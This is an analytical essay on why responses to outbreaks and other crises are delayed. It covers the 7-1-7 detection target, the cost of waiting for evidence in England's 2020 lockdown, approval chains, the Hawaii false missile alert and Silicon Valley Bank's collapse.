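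Many health ministries now time outbreak detection and response against the 7-1-7 target, which Frieden and colleagues at the public health organization Resolve to Save Lives proposed in 2021. Under the target, a country has seven days to detect an outbreak, one more to notify the authorities and another seven to complete the early response. Half the world's countries have adopted the target or are moving toward it, according to *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) from the 7-1-7 Alliance, which helps countries apply it.

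*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact definitions. For a disease that is new to an area, the detection clock starts when the first known patient develops symptoms. For a disease that is always present, it starts only when cases rise above a set level. The detection date is the day any source or system first records the event, and the notification date is the day a report reaches an authority responsible for action.

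The early response consists of seven actions:

- starting an investigation
- analyzing the spread and the risk
- confirming the cause in a laboratory
- starting treatment and infection control in health facilities
- starting countermeasures in the community
- informing the public
- setting up coordination

These definitions leave out part of the detection delay, including the first patient's incubation period and the early growth of a familiar disease. An entry in a clinic's register can count as detection even if nobody who reads it suspects an outbreak. The response figure combines the time spent deciding with the time spent acting, and most countermeasures need only have begun to count.

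By these definitions, the Congolese Ebola outbreak of 2026 missed the first two targets, with 11 days to detection and three more to notification.

The target is also the same for every disease. If each of its three parts takes the full time allowed, the total is 15 days. In that time an outbreak grows 32-fold if it doubles every three days, but by less than 50% at the pace of the Congolese outbreak in mid-July. Thai law is stricter for the most dangerous diseases, such as plague and Ebola, requiring a report within three hours and an investigation within twelve.

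### Which delay is the bottleneck

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) measures 148 outbreaks in partner countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Americas against the three targets. It also sorts 505 recorded obstacles, or "bottlenecks", by type and phase. Countries met the target for detection in 62 percent of outbreaks, for notifying the authorities in 75 percent and for completing the early response in 47 percent. They met all three in about 28 percent. If success at each step were unrelated to success at the others, that figure would be 22 percent, so countries that met one target in an outbreak tended to meet the others too.

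Response was the weakest step overall, with 45 percent of the obstacles. The most common obstacle was a lack of resources, in 30 percent of outbreaks. Low awareness or suspicion among health workers, the leading obstacle to detection, came next at 28 percent. All three targets were met in 42 percent of outbreaks of viral hemorrhagic fevers, such as Ebola and Lassa fever, but in only 18 percent of outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases.

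Bochner and colleagues found much the same in an earlier study of 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Responders usually started promptly, taking a first step within a day of notification in 80 percent of the events, but they completed the early response on time in only 49 percent. The countries chose which events to include and judged their own performance, so the percentages may not hold for other outbreaks.

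Three later studies tried to cover every recorded event in a country.

| Where and when | Events with all dates | Detection on time | Notification on time | Response on time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–22 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| 18 countries | 148 | 62% | 75% | 47% | 28% |
| Thailand, 2024–25 | 827 of 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Liberia, 2024–25 | 134 of 138 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
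| Cambodia, 2023–25 | 58 of 134 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |

In Thailand, officials missed the notification target more often than any other. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, found that the main obstacle to notification was poor coordination between public health units. Yet more than half of the obstacles that Thai staff recorded concerned detection, especially patients seeking care late. The number of obstacles recorded for a step is a poor measure of the time lost there. In Liberia, 331 of the 542 recorded obstacles concerned steps that staff had completed on time.

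Part of the Thai notification delay was time spent on laboratory tests. Doctors diagnose tuberculosis first, and that date counts as detection. Showing that the bacteria resist most drugs then takes three to twelve weeks of culture, and staff notify the authorities of the drug-resistant form only after that. Watakulsin and colleagues suggest measuring the notification delay from the date the culture result arrives. That would be fairer to the staff, but neither the detection delay nor the notification delay would then include the weeks of testing, when the patient may be infecting others.

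In Liberia, the bottleneck was the response. Jetoh and colleagues report that local teams lacked working motorbikes, fuel and laboratory reagents, and that logistical and financial problems made up about two thirds of the recorded obstacles to response. The date of the first response action was missing for nearly half of the events, so it is unclear whether teams started late or finished slowly.

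Cambodia's teams typically completed the early response within a day of notification, but they detected only 62 percent of events on time. In *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, Mom, Seng and colleagues (2026) attribute the late detection to patients who delayed seeking care or went to private clinics, which missed cases or did not report them. In one outbreak of H5N1 bird flu, private clinics mistook the illness for a common cold. Some households did not report dead poultry because they feared that officials would kill the rest of the flock without paying for it.

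Missing dates make the Thai and Cambodian results uncertain. Mom and colleagues warn that well-organized teams may also keep better records, so events with complete dates could make a country look faster than it was. If every event with incomplete dates had missed at least one target, the share meeting all three targets would fall from 48 to 21 percent in Cambodia and from 50 to 29 percent in Thailand. Liberia's records were nearly complete, but 61 percent of its events were mpox outbreaks, which may be easier to notice because mpox causes a visible rash. The rash does not guarantee quick detection, though. Liberia detected 74 percent of its mpox outbreaks within a week, while Cambodia detected none of its six that quickly.

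The studies agree most about delays that occur before any official is involved. The 7-1-7 Alliance reports that people in Cambodia, Thailand, South Sudan and Zambia sought care late, which slowed detection. The studies do not show how much illness the 7-1-7 targets prevent, and Bochner et al. and Jetoh et al. both call for research on whether meeting the targets saves lives.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

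An institution can notice harms earlier by reacting to weaker signals, but it will also raise more false alarms. Suppose a hospital sees an average of two unusual pneumonia cases a week by chance. The table shows, for three alarm thresholds, how often chance alone would set off an alarm and how much longer a real outbreak that doubles every three days would go unnoticed.

| Alarm at | False alarms in one hospital | Patients the outbreak must add in a week | Extra delay |
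|---|---|---|---|
| 3 patients a week | 17 a year | 1 | None |
| 5 patients a week | 3 a year | 3 | 4.8 days |
| 7 patients a week | 1 in four years | 5 | 7 days |

Raising the threshold from three patients to seven removes almost all the false alarms, but the outbreak is five times as large when the alarm comes. A country with a hundred such hospitals would have about 32 false alarms every week at the lowest threshold. How many of these are worth investigating depends on the harm done by waiting and by acting in error.

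Lako, Thon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, counted 414,057 alerts in South Sudan between August 2023 and July 2025, or more than 560 a day. Staff verified 7 percent of them and confirmed nine outbreaks, about one for every 46,000 alerts. With so many alerts, staff can easily fail to recognize a real signal that has already been reported.

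Some signals also take longer to interpret than others. Liu and colleagues note that a virus found in sewage may cause only mild illness, whereas one found in hospital patients is evidently making people seriously ill. So sewage testing can give an earlier warning but leave officials with more to find out before they act.

### Why a playbook needs a signal

A pre-authorized playbook takes effect only once somebody or something observes that its trigger has been met. In Cambodia, when a provincial team enters a suspected event in the national database, the system automatically messages the national response team, which begins a field investigation. This saves time after the entry, but it doesn't shorten the earlier delay when a patient stays at home or a private doctor treats bird flu as a cold.

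In the faster of the two outbreaks in the lag table, a playbook that cut the response time from nine days to one would be just in time. If patients waited two days longer before seeing a doctor, the outbreak would pass 1,000 cases before the signal arrived, and the same playbook would come too late.

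## Deliberation: what waiting for better evidence costs

A doctor who reports a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases may have found the start of an epidemic or a coincidence. Officials can act at once and risk closing a market unnecessarily, or wait for test results while cases keep doubling if it is an epidemic.

### When to act and when to wait

Let p be the probability that the threat is real and K the cost of a response that turns out to be needless. H is the harm that acting now would avert if the threat is real, minus the cost of the response itself. Acting gains H with probability p and loses K with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × K. Solving for p gives

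p > K / (K + H)

If a missed epidemic would do nine times as much harm as a needless response, officials should act once they put the chance of a real epidemic above 10 percent.

In practice, the alternative to acting now is usually acting a few days later with more information. Suppose the new evidence takes one doubling time to arrive. If the threat is real, the harm doubles in the meantime, so waiting adds as much harm as an immediate response would have left. If H is that added harm, the expected harm from waiting is p × H. Waiting can save at most (1 − p) × K, and it saves that much only if the evidence exposes every false alarm. The formula for the threshold on p is therefore the same as before, but H is now the harm from a short delay instead of the harm from doing nothing.

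In the invented market town, about 40 people were infected on 17 March. Suppose the health officers could shut the market that day. They estimate that each infection costs €10,000, that a needless closure costs €200,000, and that there is a 20 percent chance the pneumonias come from a spreading infection. A laboratory needs three days (one doubling time) to find out whether they do.

| Date | People infected if the threat is real | H | Shut the market if p is above | Expected cost of three more days | Most that three more days can gain |
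|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 40 | €400,000 | 33% | €80,000 | €160,000 |
| 20 March | 80 | €800,000 | 20% | €160,000 | €160,000 |
| 23 March | 160 | €1,600,000 | 11% | €320,000 | €160,000 |

On 17 March, waiting is the better choice as long as the test would expose more than half of all false alarms. If the laboratory then loses the sample and the officers have learned nothing new by 20 March, waiting again can at best do as well as shutting the market that day. By 23 March, the officers should shut the market even though they still think the outbreak is probably not real.

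The example assumes that a closure works as well on 23 March as on 17 March. If the outbreak exceeds the containment capacity, C, during the wait, the loss is much larger than one doubling. The example also assumes that K stays constant and that people agree on the value of preventing an infection. Finally, p stays at 20 percent only if the wait provides no evidence either way. A real outbreak would produce more patients, so a week without new patients is some evidence against one, but that evidence is weak if patients reach the hospital nine days after infection.

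K is often the easiest of these quantities to change. If the officers can reopen the market as soon as a test comes back negative, a needless closure lasts three days and might cost only €50,000. The threshold on 17 March then falls from 33 to 11 percent, so they should close the market while they wait for the test result.

### England in March 2020

The public inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19 published *Module 2 Report*, on government decisions, in November 2025. In it, the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month". Scientists already knew that the virus had left China and was causing far more serious illness there than official figures showed. Ministers knew that in the worst case they were planning for, up to 80 percent of the population would catch it, but they did not speed up the response.

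According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate if they were ill, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others. On 23 March it made staying at home compulsory. The Inquiry concluded that this lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that there would then have been about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, does not favor lockdowns in general, and thinks that if the advice of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

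The evidence officials were waiting for was badly out of date. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London who advised the government, described the delay in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). On 11 March, the most detailed national list of cases included 16 hospital patients with no link to travel. Ten days later, the first nearly complete hospital count found 2,156 patients. Even if the epidemic had doubled every three days, 16 patients would have become only about 160 in that time. Ferguson concluded that the list had missed more than 90 percent of hospital cases, and that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than the list suggested.

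A week's wait, from 16 to 23 March, was also too short for the government to learn whether its advice was working, because infections take about nine days to show up in hospital figures.

Nobody seems to have done the calculation in any form. Ferguson (2023) wrote in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that "the costs of over-reacting versus under-reacting were never formally assessed." He also wrote that SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, had little idea what ministers were trying to achieve. If ministers had said early on that hospitals must not be overwhelmed, he thinks, SAGE might have concluded sooner that drastic measures were necessary. SAGE had also adopted Imperial's estimate of how deadly the virus was as its "reasonable worst case". Ferguson suspects that this label encouraged a gradual response, because people regard a worst case as unlikely almost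 by definition. In the terms used above, the label made p look smaller than it was.

### The model behind the 23,000

The figure comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They built a model of the virus spreading through the general population, care homes and hospitals in each of England's seven health service regions. They fitted it to deaths, test results, hospital admissions, bed occupancy and surveys of antibodies in blood donors. Then they reran it with different lockdown dates.

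With the actual dates, the model produced 48,600 deaths by 1 July. With a lockdown one week earlier, it produced 25,600 (95 percent range 15,900 to 38,400). That is 23,000 fewer deaths, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000. With a lockdown one week later than the actual date, the model produced 132,800 deaths.

In February 2026 Britain's statistics regulator objected that the Inquiry's executive summary was overconfident in saying that modelling had "established" this number. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* also reported that Ferguson, one of the modellers, had confirmed that the earlier scenario brought forward the advice of 16 March as well as the lockdown. Replying for the Inquiry in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Connah (2026) accepted that "established" was too definitive.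 He pointed out that the published study had not made the scenario clear, and he stood by the finding on timing, which rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard.

The regulator's second point matters more than the wording. The figure of 23,000 deaths is for starting the whole sequence a week late, not for waiting from 16 to 23 March to turn advice into law. That wait probably caused fewer deaths because growth had already slowed.

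*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) gives growth rates for confirmed cases in England. Cases rose by about 21 percent a day at first and about 6 percent a day once the government's advice took effect, then fell by about 4 percent a day under lockdown. Arnold and colleagues found that introducing both the advice and the lockdown a week earlier would have reduced cases by 74 percent. By a rough calculation from the same growth rates, introducing only the lockdown a week earlier would have reduced them by about 40 percent. Both figures assume that the government's measures caused the changes in growth.

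Other critics reject the whole approach. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of treating speculative modelling as historical fact. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3 percent on average, and a comparison of countries in which those that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths.

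An average over early and late lockdowns is a poor guide to the value of acting a week earlier in an epidemic that is doubling every few days. The comparison of countries bears more directly on timing, but governments with worse outbreaks had more reason to act early, which could hide the benefit.

The critics have a better case against compulsion than against speed. Ferguson notes in his first statement that Swedes, mostly following advice, reduced their contacts almost as much as Danes did under mandatory rules. Sweden took longer to bring the reproduction number, R, below one. He thinks nobody can know whether advice alone would have been enough in Britain. With or without compulsion, people there would have had to cut their contacts by about as much as they did, and the sooner they did so, the fewer would have died.

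### Why a week saved less than the formula predicts

If an epidemic doubles every three days, a week's delay multiplies it by 2^(7/3), or about five. At that rate, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 39,000 of the 48,600 deaths. In the model by Knock and colleagues, the week's delay multiplied deaths by only 1.9.

| Calculation | Effect of one week | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, doubling every 3 days | 5.0 times | 39,000 |
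| Formula, doubling every 4 days | 3.4 times | 34,000 |
| Arnold and colleagues, deaths to 1 June | 3.9 times | 34,000 |
| Knock and colleagues, deaths to 1 July | 1.9 times | 23,000 |

Different estimates of the doubling time explain part of the gap. Pellis and colleagues put it at just over three days for Britain. Ferguson argues that three days is too short, because testing was expanding. Laboratories averaged 1,956 tests a day in the week from 2 March and 5,255 a day the following week, so known cases rose faster than infections. He estimates 3.7 to 4.2 days from hospital figures. If the epidemic doubles every four days, it grows 3.4-fold during a week's delay, compared with fivefold if it doubles every three.

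Arnold and colleagues' result is close to the formula's, as expected, because they used a simple exponential model. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from care homes, where about 28 percent of the deaths occurred. Knock and colleagues estimated that infections in care homes kept rising during the lockdown. Closing shops and offices did little to stop the virus once it was inside a home, because staff cannot keep their distance from the people they look after.

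A quick check suggests that this could be enough. If the earlier lockdown had saved nobody in care homes but had divided all other deaths by 3.4, about 24,000 people would have died, close to the 25,600 in the model. The check exaggerates the effect, since earlier action would presumably have kept the virus out of some homes. Arnold and colleagues also warn that their measures would have worked less well in care homes. They trust their estimate of about 21,000 fewer hospital deaths more than their total.

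Ferguson gave the Inquiry a different reason. He said the model counted deaths up to the end of November, and that with fewer infections in spring the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster. But the published figures stop on 1 July, before the autumn wave, so his reason cannot explain them.

Waiting also made the response more burdensome. Arnold and colleagues estimated that if both measures had come a week earlier, 35 days of lockdown would have brought new cases as low as the actual 69 days did. K was therefore not constant, although the market example assumes it is. Ferguson similarly concludes that a government that acts earlier can use somewhat milder measures without more people dying, provided the measures still bring R below one.

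### How people misjudge doubling

People who weigh a delay by intuition tend to underestimate H, because they expect growth to be roughly linear. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias and have studied it since the 1970s. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics make the mistake.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities in late March 2020, when the country's schools and most shops were closed. None were studying science or engineering. The students read about a country with 974 infections. Some read that infections grew by 26 percent a day and others that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. Without a calculator, some estimated the number of infections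 after 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. The correct answers are about one million infections and 30 days.

| Question | Growth given as 26% a day | Growth given as doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Infections after 30 days, median answer | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Share who underestimated growth | 90% | 67% |
| Days until one million, median answer | 30 | 30 |
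| Share who underestimated growth | 42% | 21% |

Adding 26 percent of the original 974 infections every day would give about 8,600 after a month, so the median answer of 15,000 was much closer to the result of linear growth than to the correct number. Describing the growth with doubling times made the typical answer 17 times larger, but it was still only a quarter of the correct number. When students were asked about time instead, the median answer was exactly right, however the growth was described.

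The students also estimated how many infections countermeasures would avoid in the first month if they slowed the doubling time from three days to eight. The correct answer was about 985,000, but the median answer was 8,600 among students who saw percentages and 82,000 among those who saw doubling times. When asked how much time the measures would gain before infections reached a million, the median student who saw doubling times correctly answered 50 days. Knowing about the bias did not prevent the students from showing it.

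People misjudge growth even after it has happened. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. The researchers also found that correcting this mistake increased support for social distancing.

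Neither experiment tested ministers or their advisers. Epidemiologists calculate growth instead of guessing it, but they have to explain it to people who guess. On 20 March 2020 Ferguson sent the government's chief scientific adviser an analysis showing that London's hospitals would be full within two weeks at the current rate of growth. This described growth in terms of time, the form that the Swiss students understood best. Ferguson believes that the analysis's conclusion, which other groups shared, was pivotal to the lockdown three days later, though he was not present when ministers decided.

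### The case for taking longer

Most early signals are false. Lako and colleagues found that health staff in South Sudan confirmed about one outbreak for every 46,000 alerts. If p is that small, a full response to each alert is worthwhile only when the harm averted is at least 46,000 times the cost of a needless response. Checking first is right, and a phone call or a visit is usually enough to dismiss an alert.

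Early numbers about a real threat can be wrong too, often by overstating the danger. At first, Chinese doctors tested mainly people with pneumonia or other severe breathing trouble. The death rate among known cases was therefore a poor measure of the danger to everyone who caught the virus, many of whom had mild symptoms or none.

A broad response also does harm of its own. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023) lists untreated illness, damaged education, worse mental health and a 10 percent fall in GDP among the consequences of Britain's lockdowns, though the epidemic would have caused some of this anyway. These harms belong in H as well as K because they occur even when the threat is real, and leaving them out makes almost any drastic measure look worthwhile.

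Time also lets people disagree. The second volume of the Inquiry's report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett 2025), says that scientific advisers must be able to challenge one another freely. SAGE and its modelling group wanted comparable estimates from several independent teams before relying on one. This protects against a single team's mistake, but it can be slow. On 11 February 2020, Ferguson's team published its first estimate of how many infected people would die, but the modelling group did not report such estimates until after 1 March. If infections double every four days, they double almost five times between those dates.

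Ferguson denies that SAGE suffered from groupthink, but says that its published summaries played up agreement, and that he and a colleague were expected to criticize the evidence while presenting their own teams' work. He would have different people do the analysis and the criticism. Critics could then look for errors while the analysts kept working, which might take less time than waiting for every team to agree.

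In 1976 the United States acted too soon against a flu epidemic that never came. Early that year a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. In March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole population. Injections began in October, and more than 40 million people had received one by December. The government suspended the campaign that month after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

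In March it made sense to start producing a vaccine, because production takes months and nobody could rule out an epidemic. Injecting people was a separate decision, and the government could have put it off until the virus began to spread outside the base. If an epidemic had started, vaccinating the country from stored doses would still have taken weeks. But by October, months had passed without an epidemic, which was good evidence that the probability of one was low.

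## Authorization and execution: from decision to effect

Health officers who have decided to close a market may still have to wait for a mayor's signature, and then for guards and notices. Neither wait produces new evidence about the disease. A second reader may catch a mistake in the order, but much of the time can be spent finding the right person, checking who is in charge, or moving things from one place to another.

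### Why permission takes time

Authorization can take days even if nobody objects to the measure. Officials may not know which agency is in charge, or the only person who can sign may be traveling. The law may give nobody the power to do what is needed, or give it only under certain conditions. Several people may have to approve the measure, one after another.

When a US bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000 and normally may not use its insurance fund to repay anything above that limit. *Lender of Last Resort* (Scott and Kortje) explains the exception. Two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend exceeding the limit, and the Treasury Secretary must then agree after consulting the President. The two boards can vote at the same time, but the Secretary has to wait for both.

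When approvals run in series, each approver waits for the one before, so the times add up. When they run in parallel, everyone starts at once and only the slowest approver counts. If the approvals take a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, the authorization delay is

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ in series

max(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) in parallel

For the bank rule, it is the time of the slower board plus the time the Secretary takes.

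Suppose closing the market in the invented town needs approval from a lawyer, who takes two days, the police chief, who takes one, and the council, which takes three. Approval takes six days if they review the proposal one after another, and three if they review it at the same time. About 40 people were infected when the health officers made their proposal, and cases double every three days, so the number reaches about 160 after six days and 80 after three. If the police chief answers in half a day, approval comes half a day sooner when the reviews are sequential, but no sooner when they are simultaneous, because the council still takes three days.

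Adding approvers also slows parallel approval, because it becomes more likely that one of them is slow. If each approver has an 80 percent chance of answering within a day, and their delays are unrelated, all three answer within a day 51 percent of the time. With ten approvers, that falls to 11 percent. An institution can get approval much faster by letting any one of several people sign alone. With three such people, at least one answers within a day 99 percent of the time. An order can then be approved while a mayor is absent, but only one person checks it.

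### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (HI-EMA) sent an alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state, falsely warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The night-shift supervisor had started a drill during a shift change, and an employee who believed the threat was real picked the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" to confirm. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same devices.

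Phone companies and broadcasters passed on the false alert within seconds, so it was not a doubling harm, but its detailed log makes it useful here. Oliveira (2018), in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, reconstructed the morning minute by minute for the state. The time when the governor heard comes from the preliminary report of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, in All Hawaii News' *FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018).

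| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | Phones receive the alert, and staff confirm to the first caller that it is false |
| 8:09 | Staff tell the governor and the county authorities |
| 8:13 | Staff cancel the alert, which stops further deliveries but sends no correction |
| 8:20 | The agency denies the threat on social media |
| 8:26 | An employee calls the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and does not get through |
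| 8:27 | Two employees choose the type of correction to send |
| 8:30 | FEMA agrees with the choice |
| 8:32 | The employee logs in to the alert system from elsewhere and drafts the message |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, television and radio |

Seeking permission took four minutes, from 8:26 to 8:30, and preparing and sending the message took another 13. The longest part of the delay came earlier, between 8:09 and 8:26, when staff phoned counties, answered calls from the public and the media, and posted online, but nobody began the correction.

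HI-EMA did not need FEMA's permission to retract its false missile alert. *Hawaii Emergency Management Agency Statement on Missile Launch False Alarm* (2018), issued the day of the alert, said the correction went out "after getting authorization" from FEMA's alert system. But FEMA replied that Hawaii had been free to cancel or retract its own warnings since 2012, according to *FEMA says Hawaii didn't need approval to retract missile alert* (McAvoy and Jones, 2018). HI-EMA's spokesman told McAvoy and Jones that officials had been unsure whether they could use the system for a retraction and "didn't want to pile one mistake on top of another."

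That doubt may have caused more than the four minutes of delay, since people who are unsure of their powers may also be slow to start. Oliveira found that the mistaken belief about FEMA contributed to the delay, but he gave more weight to the lack of a procedure. Staff had practiced the missile checklist 26 times, but none of its 20 steps covered a false alert. Planners at the agency had already seen that the checklist needed an "all clear" message. Oliveira concluded that the delay would not have happened if the agency had written one in the two months before the false alert. The FCC also put most of the blame on poor preparation.

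The log makes it possible to estimate what each change would have gained, assuming every step took as long as it did that morning.

| Change, added to those above it | Correction sent |
|---|---|
| None | 8:45 |
| Start at 8:09 | 8:28 |
| Draft the message while calling FEMA | 8:22 |
| Have the text ready beforehand | Soon after 8:13 |
| Know that no permission is needed | Soon after 8:09 |

Starting promptly would have saved 17 minutes without new powers or equipment. Working in parallel would have saved another six, but one employee was handling most of the steps. In the four minutes before 8:27, the employee phoned two county agencies, took a call from a television station and then tried to reach FEMA.

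Hawaii's governor, David Ige, learned of the mistake at 8:09 but did not share the agency's denial until 8:24. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, his office was slow to deny the threat publicly because he did not know the password to his Twitter account.

These delays were long compared with the time a real attack would have allowed. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) estimates that a North Korean missile would take about 20 minutes to arrive, and that the public would have 12 to 15 minutes of warning. A real missile would therefore have landed at about the time of the agency's first public denial. The state had prepared to send a warning quickly, which one employee could do with a few clicks, but it had not prepared to retract one quickly.

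Afterwards the agency added a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds, and a rule that two people must confirm every missile alert before it is sent. In written testimony to the Senate, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FCC official McGinnis (2018) explained that only the employee at the terminal had believed the threat was real, so a second person's confirmation would have prevented the alert. The extra confirmation should take a few seconds if both people are in the room, but it could use up much of the warning time if one of them has stepped out. On 13 January the day supervisor was not in the warning center when the drill began.

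### Silicon Valley Bank's last afternoon

At Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the decision came quickly but execution took too long. The Californian bank, which served technology start-ups, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On the evening of 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Over eight hours the next day, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, according to Hewlett (2023), the head of California's banking regulator. That was about 25 percent of deposits. A further $100 billion, or 62 percent, was due to leave on 10 March.

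A bank in this position can sell assets or borrow against them. The main emergency lender is the Federal Reserve, which lends through its discount window. Banks can also borrow from the Federal Home Loan Banks (FHLBs), a network of government-sponsored lenders set up to support mortgages. Both require collateral, meaning assets the lender can keep if the bank does not repay.

The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of the failure covers events only up to 8 March, the day before the run, so the account of the next two days relies mainly on Scott and Kortje and on press reporting, especially Fox Business's *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed*. All times are California time.

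| When | Step | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March, midday | SVB asks the San Francisco FHLB for a $20 billion loan | The FHLB has to sell bonds to raise the money, and it is too late in the day to sell so many |
| Afternoon | SVB asks the FHLB to move $20 billion of collateral to the Federal Reserve | The FHLB must first work out how much to keep for SVB's existing loans |
| Afternoon | SVB asks BNY Mellon, a bank that held securities for it, to send $20 billion of them to the Federal Reserve | BNY Mellon's daily deadline has passed, so SVB's chief executive phones BNY Mellon's and gets an extension |
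| 4 p.m. | The Federal Reserve's own deadline for transfers passes | The Federal Reserve requires a test transfer first, and there is no time left for it |
| 10 March, morning | The BNY Mellon transfer reaches the Federal Reserve | Customers now want another $100 billion |
| 8:15 a.m. | California's regulator closes the bank | The FHLB is still working on its transfer |

SVB mostly turned to the next lender or route only after the previous one had failed. The FHLB loan and the FHLB transfer would have used much the same collateral, so SVB could not have had both. But the securities at BNY Mellon were separate, and SVB could have asked for them at midday or earlier. Its location made the delay worse, because midday in California is 3 p.m. in New York.

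Authorization also caused some of the delay. BNY Mellon moved its deadline after one phone call between chief executives, while the Federal Reserve kept to its own. Scott and Kortje could not establish why, but they cite a report that the Federal Reserve's governors did not hear of the run until noon California time, which may have left too little time to arrange an extension. When Signature Bank in New York suffered a run the next day, the Federal Reserve did extend its hours. As in Hawaii, the power to act existed, but the people who needed it had not arranged in advance how to use it.

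SVB could have dealt with most of the obstacles months earlier. The Federal Reserve's review, as summarized by Kitco (2023), found that the bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the discount window in 2022 and lacked suitable collateral and operational arrangements. At the end of that year, it had pledged $5.3 billion in collateral to the Federal Reserve, about an eighth of what its customers asked to withdraw on 9 March.

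### What faster transfers could have fixed

With faster transfers, SVB would probably have got through 9 March. It ended the day with a cash balance of minus $958 million, according to the order closing the bank (California DFPI, 2023). Any one of the three $20 billion requests would have covered that many times over. Even the smaller loan that the FHLB offered and SVB turned down might have been enough for the day, though nobody at the bank could have known at midday how large the gap would be.

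Scott and Kortje estimate that SVB began 9 March with about $41 billion in cash, including the money from its bond sale, and paid out all of it that day. After that, the bank had to borrow to cover every withdrawal. To meet the requests for 10 March, it would have needed a loan of about $101 billion. That was about a hundred times the loan it had needed the day before, although total withdrawals would have risen only 3.4-fold, from $42 billion to $142 billion.

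The containment capacity, C, did not keep up. Even if all the collateral SVB tried to move had reached the Federal Reserve, that and the collateral already there would have supported a loan of at most $45 billion, less than half of what the bank needed. A $20 billion loan would have been more than enough at 4 p.m. on Thursday but far too small by Friday morning.

Whether SVB could have pledged enough collateral in principle is disputed. At the end of 2022 it held long-term securities with a market value of $76.2 billion and loans of $73.6 billion, about $150 billion in total. Some of these assets already backed other borrowing, and lenders advance less than the full value of collateral. Scott and Kortje argue that SVB was solvent and that the Federal Reserve should have lent against more of its assets. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told the Senate that the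 bank "did not have enough cash or collateral". The Federal Reserve has not published a calculation that settles this. In either case, lawyers and valuers could not have processed assets on this scale overnight, so SVB would have had to pledge nearly everything it owned beforehand.

### What they could not have fixed

No transfer system could have restored the value of SVB's bonds. By the end of 2022, the securities that the bank planned to hold to maturity had lost $15.1 billion in market value, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss off its balance sheet as long as it did not sell, but selling would have left almost no equity to absorb other losses. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), SVB had also removed its protection against rising interest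 rates just as rates began to rise.

Its depositors also had unusually strong reasons to leave quickly. About 94 percent of deposits were uninsured, and the ten largest depositors held an average of $1.3 billion each. Many customers shared the same investors, who advised them to withdraw, and founders passed on the news in group chats. The St. Louis Fed considers these connections more important than smartphone banking. Large companies could already move money electronically in the 1980s, so newer technology probably sped up withdrawals by hours, or a day or two at most.

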